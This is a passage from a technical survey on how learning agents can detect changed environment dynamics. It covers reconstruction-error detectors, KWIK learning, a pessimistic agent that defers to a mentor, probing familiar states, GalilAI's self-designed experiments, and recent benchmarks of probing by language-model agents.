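A more serious drawback for an exploring agent is that the merged detector's networks do not receive the action. This doesn't matter while a fixed policy always takes the same action in a given state. But if the agent starts to explore with random actions, the resulting transitions look just like those from the 500 episodes with perturbed actions, which the researchers counted as a changed environment.

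### Clean data and detection rates

Prashant and colleagues also claim that their detector is guaranteed to catch at least a fraction 1 − δ of anomalies. They base this claim on setting the threshold at the δ quantile of the reconstruction errors from clean data.

With δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the clean errors, so the promised 95% is the rate at which clean errors exceed it. That rate carries over to anomalies only if they are at least as hard to reconstruct as clean transitions, and the clean data cannot establish that. For example, a jammed robot that stands still may be easier to reconstruct than a healthy one that walks. A detector that fired at random on 95% of all steps would give the same guarantee without that assumption.

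Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use the ensemble to reduce false alarms. The detector fires only if all five errors exceed the threshold. If the errors were independent, this rule would reduce false alarms from 95% to 77% of clean steps. It would also weaken the guarantee, because the detection rate would fall to 77% for any anomaly whose errors resemble clean ones.

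The standard guarantee, which *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* restates, covers only clean examples. To bound missed detections as well, an engineer has to specify what counts as an anomaly. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* can offer both kinds of guarantee because it defines an anomaly in terms of lost performance.

### A limited number of requests

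A supervisor can answer only so many requests and stops answering if most are needless. Separating the causes helps because a request that includes the likely cause is more useful to the supervisor. Sparse training data calls for a demonstration, while changed dynamics call for a repair.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied how many times a learner must request the correct output if it must not guess wrongly. In their framework, KWIK, the target function is unknown but belongs to a known class. At each step the learner receives an input and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". If it answers "I don't know", it then observes the output, perhaps with noise. The probability that any prediction in a run is off by more than ε must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound.

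The guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs, so unlike a threshold calibrated on one policy, it covers any visitation distribution. Li and colleagues designed the framework for learners whose own behaviour affects which examples they see.

The bound depends on what the learner may assume. If the box's slide is known to be a constant times the square of the release speed, one noise-free push is enough. If the slide could be any quadratic function of speed, the learner needs pushes at three different speeds. If it could be any function at all, the learner has to return "I don't know" at every new speed. Noise increases the number of observations needed. Estimating a single probability to within ε = 0.1 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) may take ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), or about 185, observations.

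Li and colleagues give a simple algorithm for a finite class of functions and noise-free observations. It keeps every function that fits the observations so far, predicts when they all agree, and outputs "I don't know" when they differ. If the class consists of worlds A and B of the sliding box, the algorithm predicts at speeds up to 1, where the two agree. At speed 2, A gives a slide of 4 units and B gives 2.5, so the algorithm outputs "I don't know" and observes the actual slide. A slide of 4 units eliminates B, while a slide of 3 eliminates both and proves that the target function is outside the class.

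A learner that can answer "I don't know" suggests a way to separate the two causes. That answer would indicate sparse training data, while a confident prediction that fails would indicate changed dynamics. Li and colleagues mention anomaly detection as a possible use, but their framework is not enough by itself because it assumes that the target never changes. Their learner also observes outputs only after answering "I don't know", so it would miss a change at an input it had already learned to predict. A forward-model detector observes every next state, so it could detect such a change.

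The other weak point is that the hypothesis class may not contain the true dynamics. A learner that considered only quadratics would confidently predict a slide of 4 at speed 2. In world B that prediction would be wrong, and the error would look like a shift although nothing had changed. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem, which *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) later studied.

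Forbidding wrong guesses can also greatly increase the number of requests. For rules that require several of n yes-or-no conditions to hold at once, a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) requests. With 20 conditions, the bounds are 21 mistakes and roughly a thousand requests. As *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) explains, KWIK corresponds to an infinite penalty for a mistake and a finite penalty for abstaining. In practice, both penalties are finite. If a wrong prediction is 20 times as bad as a request, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 5%.

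An agent can also combine requests with exploration. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison combined a teacher's demonstrations with the agent's own exploration. Their model learners mix KWIK with the older approach of tolerating a bounded number of mistakes.

### Deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) instead describes an agent that never has to name a cause. The agent is an idealised Bayesian learner with a countable set of world-models, whose probabilities it updates as evidence arrives. Each world-model gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the whole history, so the set can include one in which friction drops on the hundredth day and another in which it never does. The agent therefore treats a shift in dynamics like any other feature of the world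 that it does not yet know.

The agent ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a share β of the total. It then picks the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of those models. Such an agent avoids anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who can choose the action on its behalf. At each step the agent

1. draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities
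2. calculates the value of following that mentor in that world
3. defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

They prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns an event E that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. The agent never causes E for the first time, except perhaps through an action the mentor chose, with probability at least

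1 − (1 − β)/(c·w).

Here w is the initial probability of the true world-model. The proof also uses a second model, which is identical to the true one except that reward is zero forever once E happens. The initial probability of this second model divided by w is c. With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a β of 0.9999 gives a guarantee of 90%, but a β of 0.99 gives no guarantee because the expression is negative.

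The proof uses the two-worlds argument to derive a rule for caution. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the true world from one that is identical except that E leads to disaster. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the disastrous world among those it considers possible and refuses to trigger E, without needing to recognise E or have anyone define it.

The pessimistic agent's policy is intractable to compute except for very simple sets of models. The set must also contain the true world, and the mentor must be available whenever the agent asks for help. Cohen and Hutter give no finite limit on the number of requests, so the agent may need its mentor for a very long time, though it can cope with change. KWIK has a finite limit but needs a target that stays fixed.

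### Probing a familiar state

The agent can run a test without asking anyone. It returns to a state where it has plenty of data, repeats an action whose result it knows, and compares the new result with the old one. For example, if a box released at speed 2 has just slid 4 units, the arm can release one at speed 0.5. A slide of 0.25 units means the table's friction there is unchanged, and a slide of 2.5 units means it has dropped.

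In the familiar states of the earlier example, the detector fires on 90% of steps after a shift and on 0.5% of steps without one. An alarm during a probe multiplies the odds of a shift by 0.9/0.005 = 180. A probe with no alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.995, or about a tenth, so three such probes divide the odds by about 1,000 if they are independent. The exploring agent's alarms are correct 5.5% of the time. Starting from that probability of a shift, one alarm on a familiar action raises it to 91%, while three probes with no alarm lower it to about 1 in 17,000.

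These figures apply to a global shift, which also alters familiar transitions. Probes of familiar transitions cannot detect a change confined to the place where the alarm went off. In the sliding box example, smoothing out the rough strip of world B does not change the push at speed 0.5. Suppose half of the explorer's 5.5% came from such local changes. After three quiet probes, the probability of a shift would still be 2.8%, nearly all of it local, and further probes would not lower it. The agent can then keep its old data and collect more where the alarm occurred. This is the right remedy both for a gap in the data and for a change inside that gap.

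The probe has to exercise the part that may have changed. Moving an empty gripper, for example, won't detect a heavier box. Several different familiar movements are better than one push repeated three times, because a fault that doesn't affect that push will be missed every time. Some agents, such as a walker that has fallen over, cannot go back unless someone can reset them, as Vicco Zarate and Vicco reset their simulation.

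### Agents that design their own experiments

Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021), in *GalilAI*, let the agent work out which experiment to run. They give the example of an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in many crosswinds and then loses an engine. It may attribute the strange motion to a strong wind and increase the fuel flow, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might swing the nose from side to side and infer from the poor response that an engine has failed.

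GalilAI draws a slightly different distinction from the one between sparse training data and changed dynamics. It counts a new value of a property that varied during training, such as the mass of a block, as familiar, and a new value of a property that stayed constant, such as the health of the motors, as a change. When a robot fails to lift a block, GalilAI proceeds in three steps.

1. It finds the training environments that most resemble the new one, here those with heavy blocks.
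2. It searches for a sequence of actions that splits the outcomes in all these environments into two well-separated groups.
3. If the new environment ends up alone in its group, it reports a change. A light block in a weak grip behaves like a heavy block only until the right experiment separates them.

On a simulated three-fingered robot, Sontakke and colleagues' method detected every change in how often the robot received sensor readings, with no false alarms in ten runs per setting. It also raised no false alarms for motor damping and block mass, but it missed small changes. With simulated walking and hopping bodies, it often missed 20% changes in body mass, and changes in gravity were hardest to detect near the normal value. The method found quite sensible experiments, in which the agent let itself fall to measure gravity regardless of its own mass and used its body as a sail to detect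 wind. A baseline that compared forward models of the old and new environments did worse.

The drawback is that the agent has to search for its experiment in the new environment as well as the old ones. That search takes many trials, and an aircraft with a failed engine can't run that many. The agent also needs access to its training environments during the search. Repeating a familiar action requires neither many trials nor that access, although it may be a poor test of the particular fault.

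More recent work on probing mostly concerns agents built on language models. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, people and five models from 2025 explored small grid worlds that they could reset at any time. People reset every environment at least once and tended to repeat similar actions afterwards, which is close to the probe described above. The overlap between their actions before and after a reset was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. One model never used the reset in 31 of the 43 environments. The researchers suspect that people use resets to test hypotheses, but they did not establish that this is why people scored better than the models.

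In *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026), an agent keeps a list of beliefs, such as whether a door is locked, and can use one step to probe the true value of one of them. It chooses which belief to probe by adding four scores: how much the belief matters to the task, how closely it relates to the next action, how long ago the agent last checked it, and how unsure the agent is. Agents that probed this way ended with more accurate beliefs than agents that did not probe, but had fewer steps left for the task. The probes reveal the current state and not the transition law, so they would show that a door is unlocked but would not detect a worn hinge.

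*AdaExploreBench* comes closer to testing whether the law has changed. An agent there can submit cases it chooses and learn the payoffs of all four actions before it commits to one. It could therefore resubmit a case whose payoffs it already knows and see whether they have changed. None of these systems connects its probes to a forward-model alarm or chooses them by how much training data the model had. An agent with an unexplained residual would need to do both.
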